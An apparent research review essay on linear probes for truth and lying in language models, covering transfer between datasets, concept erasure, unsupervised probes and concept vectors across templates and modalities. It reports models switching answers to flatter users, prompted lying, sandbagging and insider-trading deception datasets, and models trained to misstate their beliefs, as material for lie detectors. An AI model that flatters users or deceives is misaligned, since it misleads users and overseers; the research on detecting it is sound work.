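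The probes were trained on the concatenated outputs of selected attention heads from different layers, so they also don't give a single direction in the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream scored at least three points lower.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* asks whether probes that fail to transfer between datasets can still share a direction. The researchers built datasets for five types of truth:

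| Type | Example of a true or acceptable statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them true. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing benchmark.

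Another dataset covers sycophantic lying. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the honest examples, the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's answer on 8.5% of questions.

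Prompts in the expectation-inverted dataset tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers count true statements as lies. They also used three existing deception datasets, on roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging.

Within each dataset, logistic probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five truth types worked well on the others, but reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. An AUROC that far below 0.5 suggests that the probe had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

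Transfer among the five types is encouraging, but four of them share cues because Gemini produced their false statements by altering true ones, often by adding "not" or changing a number. Transfer to the ethical examples is stronger evidence because they come from a different source and have a different format.

The researchers then trained one probe on all ten datasets. On each dataset, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single dataset doesn't find it.

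How far sycophantic lying resembles other falsehoods also depends on the model's training. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, before the training that turns them into chat assistants, probes for the four non-ethical truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The Qwen models showed a similar decline in alignment, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

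### Does a pooled probe show a shared axis?

The joint probe's success establishes that one direction can separate the labels in all ten datasets. It doesn't follow that the datasets share a feature, because a pooled probe can add up several separate ones. Suppose that the shared axis in the worked example had length zero, so that template A's class difference were (0, 2, 0) and template B's (0, 0, 2). The average, (0, 1, 1), would still separate both templates almost perfectly, using a different coordinate for each. The table compares this case with the original example, again with $\sigma = 0.3$:

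| Templates pooled | Shared axis? | AUROC on the training templates | AUROC on a new template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 2 | No | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 9 | No | 0.94 | 0.50 |

A probe trained on pooled data from nine templates does well on all nine even when the templates have no direction in common. Only testing the probe on a new template clearly shows whether they share one.

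The researchers scored their joint probe by five-fold cross-validation, which tests it on new examples from the datasets it was trained on. This guards against memorised examples, but it can't rule out that the probe's direction is a sum of separate features. They raise this possibility when discussing why the general direction fails to steer the model.

Because of the expectation-inverted data, a direction that works on all ten datasets is especially unlikely to represent literal truth. The probe has to rank true statements above false ones in the ordinary prompts and below them after the instruction to be dishonest. It could do this by detecting whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for, or by combining literal truth with a separate feature for the dishonest role.

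A stronger test is to train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. The omitted dataset should not be used to choose the layer or the probe's settings. Liu and colleagues followed this rule by tuning their probes only on the training tasks. For sycophancy, training on the four truth types gave a discouraging AUROC of 0.62, although a pool that also included the other lying datasets might do better.

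A probe can succeed on a held-out dataset even if no feature is common to all the datasets. If each dataset shares features with a few others, a larger training pool is more likely to include one that shares features with the held-out dataset, so held-out accuracy rises with the size of the pool. A held-out template is therefore more informative if it differs from all the training templates in a specific way, such as negation or a dishonest role, than if it is chosen at random.

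### Erasing directions

Erasure starts from the unwanted feature instead of the concept. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, a researcher first trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted feature. The next step removes the part of every activation that lies along the classifier's direction $w$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

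The researcher then trains a new classifier on the projected activations and repeats the process until new classifiers do no better than guessing. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word vectors and reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender bias from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only the information that linear classifiers can use.

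INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's direction usually differs from the difference between the class means. In Haufe and colleagues' Gaussian example, the class difference is (3, 0), but the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). Projecting out (1, 2) leaves a class difference of (2.4, −1.2), which is 89% as long as the original, and an AUROC of 0.97. Projecting out (1, 0) makes the class means equal in one step, after which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

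*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two approaches for removing gender from word vectors. A single projection along the difference of means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed other relations between words less, changing fewer of their nearest neighbours.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the class means with the smallest possible change to the activations:

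1. Subtract the overall mean and rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening.
2. Find the direction in which the whitened activations vary with the unwanted label.
3. Keep only the part of each activation along this direction and undo the rescaling.
4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

With two classes, this removes one dimension. Belrose and colleagues prove that it makes the smallest change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance, that any affine transformation can make while hiding the label from linear classifiers.

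Erasing a template differs from centring it because projection removes everything along the chosen direction. In the worked example, the balanced templates differ by the offset (0, 2, 2). Projecting out this direction turns the class differences (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) into (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Their cosine falls from 0.2 to −0.33, and probe A's AUROC on template B falls from 0.85 to 0.09, because the erased direction had separated true from false in the same order under both templates. However, the average of the two projected directions is (1, 0, 0), the shared axis. Erasure can therefore ruin transfer between single-template probes while improving an averaged probe.

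### General and specific truth directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* applies both erasure methods to truth, looking for directions that work on all datasets, on only one, or on some. To find the first two kinds, the researchers applied INLP in stages. They trained a probe on all the datasets, projected out its direction, and repeated this until they had five mutually perpendicular general directions. The most general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading.

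They next removed directions shared by groups of datasets and finally ran INLP on each dataset alone. Most directions from this last stage were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others. They reported having removed 14 directions by then in the main text, but 22 in an appendix.

Like the joint probe, each general direction could be just a sum of separate features. The specific directions are better evidence that a dataset contains label information of its own, but it is less clear whether that information concerns truth. A direction that works only on fictional statements could represent fictional truth or some pattern in the writing of the model that generated the false statements.

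The researchers tested for directions of intermediate generality by using LEACE to erase the label of one truth type and then retraining all the probes. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, but probes for the other types still classified their own data perfectly. Probes still transferred between some pairs of the remaining datasets but not others, and which pairs depended on the type erased. The researchers infer that the types share overlapping sets of directions. In a model fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six datasets have the greatest weight.

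That model assumes erasing one type removes every direction it shares with any other type. But LEACE removes one dimension per binary label, and that dimension may contain little of what the types share. In the worked example, projecting out template A's class difference removes only a fifth of the shared axis, measured by squared length, and leaves template B's class difference with 98% of its length. The selective failures are evidence of overlap, but the estimate of three to six datasets depends on an assumption that LEACE doesn't meet.

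The researchers also tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They paired questions from a factual benchmark with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. They then added a scaled truth direction at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong}).$$

Most of the specific directions raised the difference slightly, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one, and close to zero when the wrong answer was more likely. The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general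 direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

The comparison favours specific directions because most of them came from factual datasets and the benchmark is factual. The general direction also had to fit sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A test on sycophantic answers could reverse the ranking. With effects this small, a comparison with random directions of the same length would also help. The result does show that a direction can separate labels across many datasets without being useful to add to the model.

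### When erasing the template erases the concept

Erasing a template is most tempting when it is confounded with the label, and that is also when erasure does the most damage. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of true statements under the two templates. The difference between the templates' average activations is

$$\bar x_A - \bar x_B = (o_A - o_B) + (\pi_A - \pi_B)\,s + (\pi_A - \tfrac12)\,u_A - (\pi_B - \tfrac12)\,u_B.$$

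If half the statements in each template are true, the difference between the template means is just the offset. If 90% of A statements and 10% of B statements are true, the difference in the worked example becomes (0.8, −1.2, −1.2), and its first coordinate comes entirely from the shared axis. If all A statements are true and all B statements are false, the difference between the template means is also the difference between the class means, so equalising the template means makes the label unreadable.

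Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that INLP can destroy a concept under much weaker correlation. Their main task was recognising whether one sentence contradicts another, and the feature to remove was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Their initial classifier didn't use these words, so successful removal would have left its accuracy unchanged, but INLP reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing at every correlation they tested except zero. On synthetic data, accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was stronger.

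The damage occurs because the classifier for the unwanted feature also uses features of the main task. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the classifier could predict the unwanted feature perfectly without them, because using them widens the margin between the classes. Stopping the erasure early doesn't solve the problem. In one synthetic experiment, by the time the main classifier's accuracy began to drop, it depended more on the unwanted feature than it had before any erasure.

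One suggested check is to test the probe on examples that break the correlation between template and label. If statements under template A are mostly true and those under template B are mostly false, these examples are the false statements under A and the true statements under B. A probe that relies on the template does badly on them. Its accuracy there can be compared with that of a probe trained on a single template, where the template can't predict the label.

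LEACE avoids the tilted classifiers but not the underlying conflict. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that when a feature and a label are associated, no linear score can meet three conditions at once: equal averages for both values of the feature, different averages for the two labels, and no dependence of the average on the feature among examples with the same label. In terms of templates, suppose that a probe separates true from false by the same distance $d$ under both. Equal template averages then require it to score A statements lower than B statements with the same label, by

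$$(\pi_A - \pi_B)\,d.$$

If 90% of A statements and 10% of B statements are true, this shift cancels 80% of the gap between true A statements and false B statements. If the classes are three standard deviations apart within each template, the AUROC is 0.98 within a template but only 0.66 between true A statements and false B statements. When the templates are equally large, these pairs make up 81% of all true–false pairs, so the overall AUROC is about 0.73.

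The remedy is to remove the differences between templates separately among true and among false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues do something similar in a refinement of INLP that trains the unwanted-feature classifier in each round on examples from only one class of the main task. Similarly, He and colleagues adapt LEACE so that one transformation equalises the averages within both classes. They tested it on image models rather than language models. In one test on chest X-rays, they wanted to hide chest tubes but keep the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. For linear classifiers, the adapted method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost, without making classifiers substantially better at detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

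This version needs both labels under each template, as does the balanced training that Devbunova used for the paired probe. In the worked example, the templates differ by (0, −1, −3) among true statements and by (0, −3, −1) among false ones. Removing both directions leaves only the first coordinate, whatever the shares of true statements. This result depends on where the offset happens to lie, which also helped the pooled logistic probe. If the offset lay along a fourth coordinate, the method would remove the offset and the disagreement between the two class differences, leaving (1, 1, 1). Templates A and B agree along that direction, so only a third template could show that part of it is not shared.

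## What it would mean for two datasets to share a concept

Pooling and erasure can produce a direction that works on many datasets without settling whether those datasets share a concept. Part of the difficulty is that "shared concept" can stand for at least five different claims about a model's activations:

| Claim | Typical measurement |
|---|---|
| Both datasets give the same vector | Cosine similarity |
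| Their probes give the same scores on new data | Covariance-weighted cosine |
| Their label information lies in overlapping subspaces | Angles between the sets of directions found in each |
| Several concepts have the same relations to one another in both | Match between two tables of pairwise similarities |
| Their vectors have the same effect on the model | Change in output after adding each vector |

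Two probes can score prompts similarly even when their weight vectors differ. For example, probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) rank prompts almost identically when the second coordinate barely varies, although the cosine between their weights is −0.98. Identical vectors do give identical scores, but both probes could have learned the same confound.

A subspace contains all combinations of a few directions. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one from each dataset, a simple measure of overlap is

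$$\frac1k\lVert U_A^\top U_B\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/D$ for random ones in $D$ dimensions. Subspaces can overlap completely while probes fail to transfer. In Bürger and colleagues' account of negation, affirmative statements give the direction $g + p$ and negated ones $g - p$. If $g$ and $p$ are perpendicular and equally long, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities is useless on negated statements about animals. Yet two datasets that each contain both kinds of statement, one about cities and one about animals, would give the same plane.

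Two datasets can share the relations between concepts even if they represent each concept with a different vector. Suppose dataset A represents two concepts as (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and dataset B represents them as (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The two concepts have a cosine of 0.6 within each dataset, but each concept's vector in A is perpendicular to its vector in B. A study of truth alone can't test for shared relations, because with only one concept, some rotation always maps its vector in one dataset to any vector of the same length in the other.

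Two different vectors can also have the same effect, because part of what a researcher adds may not affect later layers. If no later layer responds to a direction $z$, adding $v + 3z$ has the same effect as adding $v$, although the cosine between $v$ and $v + 3z$ is only 0.32 when $v$ and $z$ are perpendicular and equally long. A direction can also separate labels well but steer the model badly, as the general truth direction did.

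### From different directions to different concepts

One common argument starts from a low cosine:

1. The directions from two datasets differ by more than sampling noise.
2. One concept yields one direction in every dataset.
3. Therefore, the model represents different concepts in the two datasets.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the best defence of the second premise in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose four requirements for a belief-like representation. One is uniformity, which means that the same decoding method must work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If the direction flipped with the subject, they would count that as a different method. They require uniformity because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, and a representation that needs a new labelled dataset for every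 subject wouldn't help them do that.

This is a good reason to want one direction, but it doesn't show that every concept has one. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single internal representation of them. They also allow that a method could use several vectors and still be uniform if it chose the layer by a known rule. For example, it could use later layers for complex sentences if their truth became readable later than that of simple ones.

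Another of their requirements, coherence, is closer to what template independence should mean. It requires that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning not change the belief the method extracts. This applies to a decoder's scores, so a pooled probe could meet it even if each template's own direction were quite different. In the additive model, two templates give $s + u_A$ and $s + u_B$, which can be far apart even though they share $s$. A low cosine therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the whole label difference is not the same vector in both datasets.

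### From successful transfer to a shared concept

The opposite argument starts from a probe that works on new data:

1. A probe trained on dataset A separates the labels in dataset B.
2. It must therefore use something that varies with the label in both.
3. Nothing except the concept varies with the label in both.
4. Therefore, the probe detects the concept, and the datasets share it.

The third premise is most plausible when the datasets have little else in common. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that agreement between two very similar methods shows only that a psychological test is reliable, while evidence that it measures the intended trait comes from agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Likewise, if datasets differ in wording, subject, source and layout, a rival feature has to stay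 correlated with the label despite all of those differences.

The objection is that researchers label all the datasets in the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a truth dataset needs statements that the model probably knows and whose truth hardly anyone disputes. This excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and favours statements whose truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe that tracked one of these properties instead of truth would also transfer well, so transfer to another dataset built in the same way would not rule these properties out.

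Lie detection may have a similar problem, because many datasets obtain lies by prompting for them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four detectors on prompted lies from 31 open-weight models, and all four improved as the models became more capable. But on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. The drop suggests that the probes relied on something specific to prompted lying, although the training could also have changed how the models represent a lie.

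### Labels that coincide

Both arguments go wrong when several properties share a label. Suppose a model has three perpendicular directions of length one: $t$ for true, $b$ for widely believed and $e$ for expected by the user. On ordinary facts, all three change together. In a dataset of common misconceptions, the false statements are the popular ones ("Napoleon was unusually short"). On "opposite day", the instruction that Lampinen and colleagues used, the user expects false answers. With truth as the label and the usual noise of 0.3, a probe trained on ordinary facts does as follows:

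| Test data | Class difference | Cosine with the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | $t + b + e$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| Misconceptions | $t - b + e$ | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary facts on opposite day | $t + b - e$ | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Misconceptions on opposite day | $t - b - e$ | −0.33 | 0.09 |

If we inferred different concepts from different directions, we would count several concepts of truth here, although $t$ is the same in every row. Inferring a shared concept from transfer would be wrong if the model had no $t$ at all, because two datasets of ordinary facts would still give the same direction, $b + e$, and their probes would transfer almost perfectly.

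Averaging the four class differences leaves exactly $t$, so the remedy is to cross the properties, not just add datasets. Deception researchers could cross falsehood with deception in this way. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some can reliably mislead without saying anything false. Misleading statements that aren't false would distinguish a probe for falsehood from one for deception.

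Some properties can't be varied independently of truth in a supervised dataset. For example, the dataset can't include true statements that nobody can recognise as true, because someone has to label them. Mistaken labels make it even harder to separate truth from belief. Levinstein and Herrmann note that one widely used dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true. If enough labels matched common belief instead of the truth, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth.

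Accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares on his own tips. Intervening on the activations can test whether a model uses a representation, but the same belief can have different effects. As Herrmann and Levinstein observe, accurate beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, and their outputs will differ.

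### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search appears to avoid the labelling problem. Each question appears once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", giving the activations $x^+$ and $x^-$, and the method trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second penalises answers near one half. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that minimising these terms doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature $h$ of the question, such as whether it mentions a city, setting $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero. The proof doesn't establish that a linear probe can compute every such feature or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

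In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. Two simpler methods, based on principal components and clustering, detected the added word instead, as did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some with 100% accuracy.

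In another experiment, each prompt included a random opinion of the review from a character called Alice, and the methods mostly predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might represent what Alice believes, or might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer.

In a subtler version, the model had to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of that text. Earlier examples showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while the probes remained accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so the same activations supported both a direction for the correct answer and one for Alice's answer. The two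 simpler methods usually gave the correct answer in this version.

Supervised logistic regression worked well throughout. The labels helped because the distracting feature, Alice's opinion, didn't always agree with them. If Alice had always been right, the labels could not have separated her opinion from the truth.

Adding more consistency requirements may not solve this. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps to predict what they write, and those beliefs can be consistent too. Levinstein and Herrmann make the point with probability. For any property $P$ of a sentence $x$,

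$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1,$$

so "true and commonly believed" passes the same negation check as "true".

### Comparing concepts as well as templates

A cosine between two truth directions is easier to interpret beside directions for other concepts. Campbell and Fiske call every test a "trait-method unit", because its scores reflect both the trait it is meant to measure and the way it measures it. To separate the two, they measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. For probes, concepts take the place of traits and templates the place of methods. Their four requirements become:

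1. Directions for the same concept under different templates have a cosine clearly above zero.
2. This cosine is higher than those between different concepts under different templates.
3. It is also higher than those between different concepts under the same template.
4. The concepts have the same pattern of relations within and between templates.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. In a 1934 study, pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Much of the agreement between the ratings probably came from using the same method for both, and a researcher who saw only the ratings might mistake it for evidence that courteous children are honest.

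The following cosines are invented. The diagonal gives the cosine between directions from two halves of the same dataset:

| | Truth, template A | Sentiment, template A | Truth, template B | Sentiment, template B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, template A | 0.95 | | | |
| Sentiment, template A | 0.45 | 0.94 | | |
| Truth, template B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.96 | |
| Sentiment, template B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

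Sentiment passes the first three requirements, since its cosine of 0.55 across templates is higher than every cosine between different concepts. Truth has a cosine of 0.30 across templates. That is well above the cosines between truth and sentiment directions from different templates (0.08 and 0.10) but below those from the same template (0.45 and 0.40), so each truth direction is more similar to the sentiment direction from its own template than to the other truth direction. Template offsets can't cause this, because they cancel within each template. But if both tasks ask for "yes" or "no", the expected answer varies with the label in both, so both directions can partly encode that answer.

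Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, provide real data for such a comparison. They made simulated street scenes that differ in one respect at a time and trained probes on six small models that take images and text. Each of four concepts had two datasets:

| Concept | Datasets | Answers |
|---|---|---|
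| Presence | Pedestrian; traffic barrel | Yes, No |
| Count | Pedestrians; traffic barrels | Zero to Four |
| Spatial relationship | Truck's active blinker; pedestrian's side of the road | Left, Right |
| Orientation | Pedestrian; bicycle | Left, Right |

Directions for the same concept were generally more similar to each other than to directions for other concepts. The pattern was weaker for presence and spatial relationship in one model, InternVL3.5, and for orientation the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.20.

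If the object is treated as the method, only presence and count are tested with both pedestrians and barrels. The third requirement then is that the direction for pedestrian presence should be closer to the direction for barrel presence than to the direction for pedestrian count. The reported results meet this requirement. But each concept also uses the same answer words for both objects, and the compared directions come from the final token at the last layer, just before the model produces its answer. A direction from "No" to "Yes" could therefore produce the same agreement without any shared visual concept.

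This explanation also predicts similar directions for spatial relationship and orientation, the two concepts with "Left" and "Right" as answers. The orientation probes were too inaccurate for their low cosines to be much evidence against it. A better test would be to ask whether the road is clear, so that the correct answer is "No" when a pedestrian is present. If the direction then reversed, it would represent the answer rather than the pedestrian's presence.

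Steering provides some evidence that the answer words are not the whole explanation. Theodoridis and colleagues asked for a brief description of an image, not a "Yes" or "No", and one model stopped mentioning the pedestrian when they added a presence direction at an early layer. But that direction came from a different layer and different tokens than the directions in the cosine comparison, so the result doesn't show what the compared directions represent.

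### Emotions in stories and faces

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that matching directions and matching relations do not always occur together. It uses examples of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from seven sources: three sets of stories, two collections of real faces, synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes. For each source and each of three models, an emotion's vector is its average activation minus the average over all six emotions. Xing, Liu and colleagues also removed directions along which neutral examples vary and scaled each vector to length one.

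Within one model, story and image vectors for the same emotion had average cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. To test whether the emotions were related to each other in the same way in both sets, Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best matched five story vectors to their image counterparts, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the rotated vector had a cosine of 0.29 to 0.53 with the correct image vector, and all 27 comparisons passed a permutation test. The permutation test is needed because subtracting a common average makes the six vectors depend on one another, so five of them can carry information about the sixth even if the emotions don't correspond.

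RAF-DB, a collection of real faces, was the exception. Its cosines after rotation were only 0.08 to 0.21, and four of nine comparisons passed. In its vectors, disgust is nearer to happiness and fear is nearer to anger, while in the other sources disgust is more often close to anger and fear to surprise. A source can therefore change how concept vectors relate to one another as well as the direction of each one.

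Xing and colleagues compared the relations among the six emotions by correlating their pairwise similarities in one set of vectors with those in another. The relations varied more with the source of the examples than with the model. The median correlation was 0.66 between different sources in the same model, and 0.95 between different models given the same source.

Despite the low cosines, story vectors steered all three models almost as well as image vectors did. Adding an image vector to Qwen3-VL's activations while it processed an image of a face raised the log probability of the matching emotion by 4.96, which multiplies the probability by about 140, and lowered the log probabilities of the other five emotions by an average of 1.43. The added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, so this doesn't show that shorter story and image vectors would have equally similar effects.

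The cosines between models were near zero, but this is weak evidence that the concepts differ because each model has its own arbitrary coordinates. Emotion vectors from Ministral-3 had essentially no selective effect when added directly to Qwen3-VL. Xing and colleagues then fitted a rotation between the two models' activations for 3,000 ordinary photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. After rotation, the average cosine for one set of faces rose to 0.47, and the Ministral-3 vectors raised the matching emotion's log probability by 3.33.

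They also aligned all three models and averaged the vectors across models and sources, giving one vector for each of the six emotions. The differences among these averages span a subspace of at most five dimensions. The original vectors had an average cosine of about 0.6 with their projections onto this subspace, so a little over a third of their squared length lay inside it. In Qwen3-VL, the part inside the subspace steered the model slightly more strongly than the whole vector, while the part outside had very little effect. The low cosine between story and image vectors may therefore come largely from components that barely affect which emotion the model reports.
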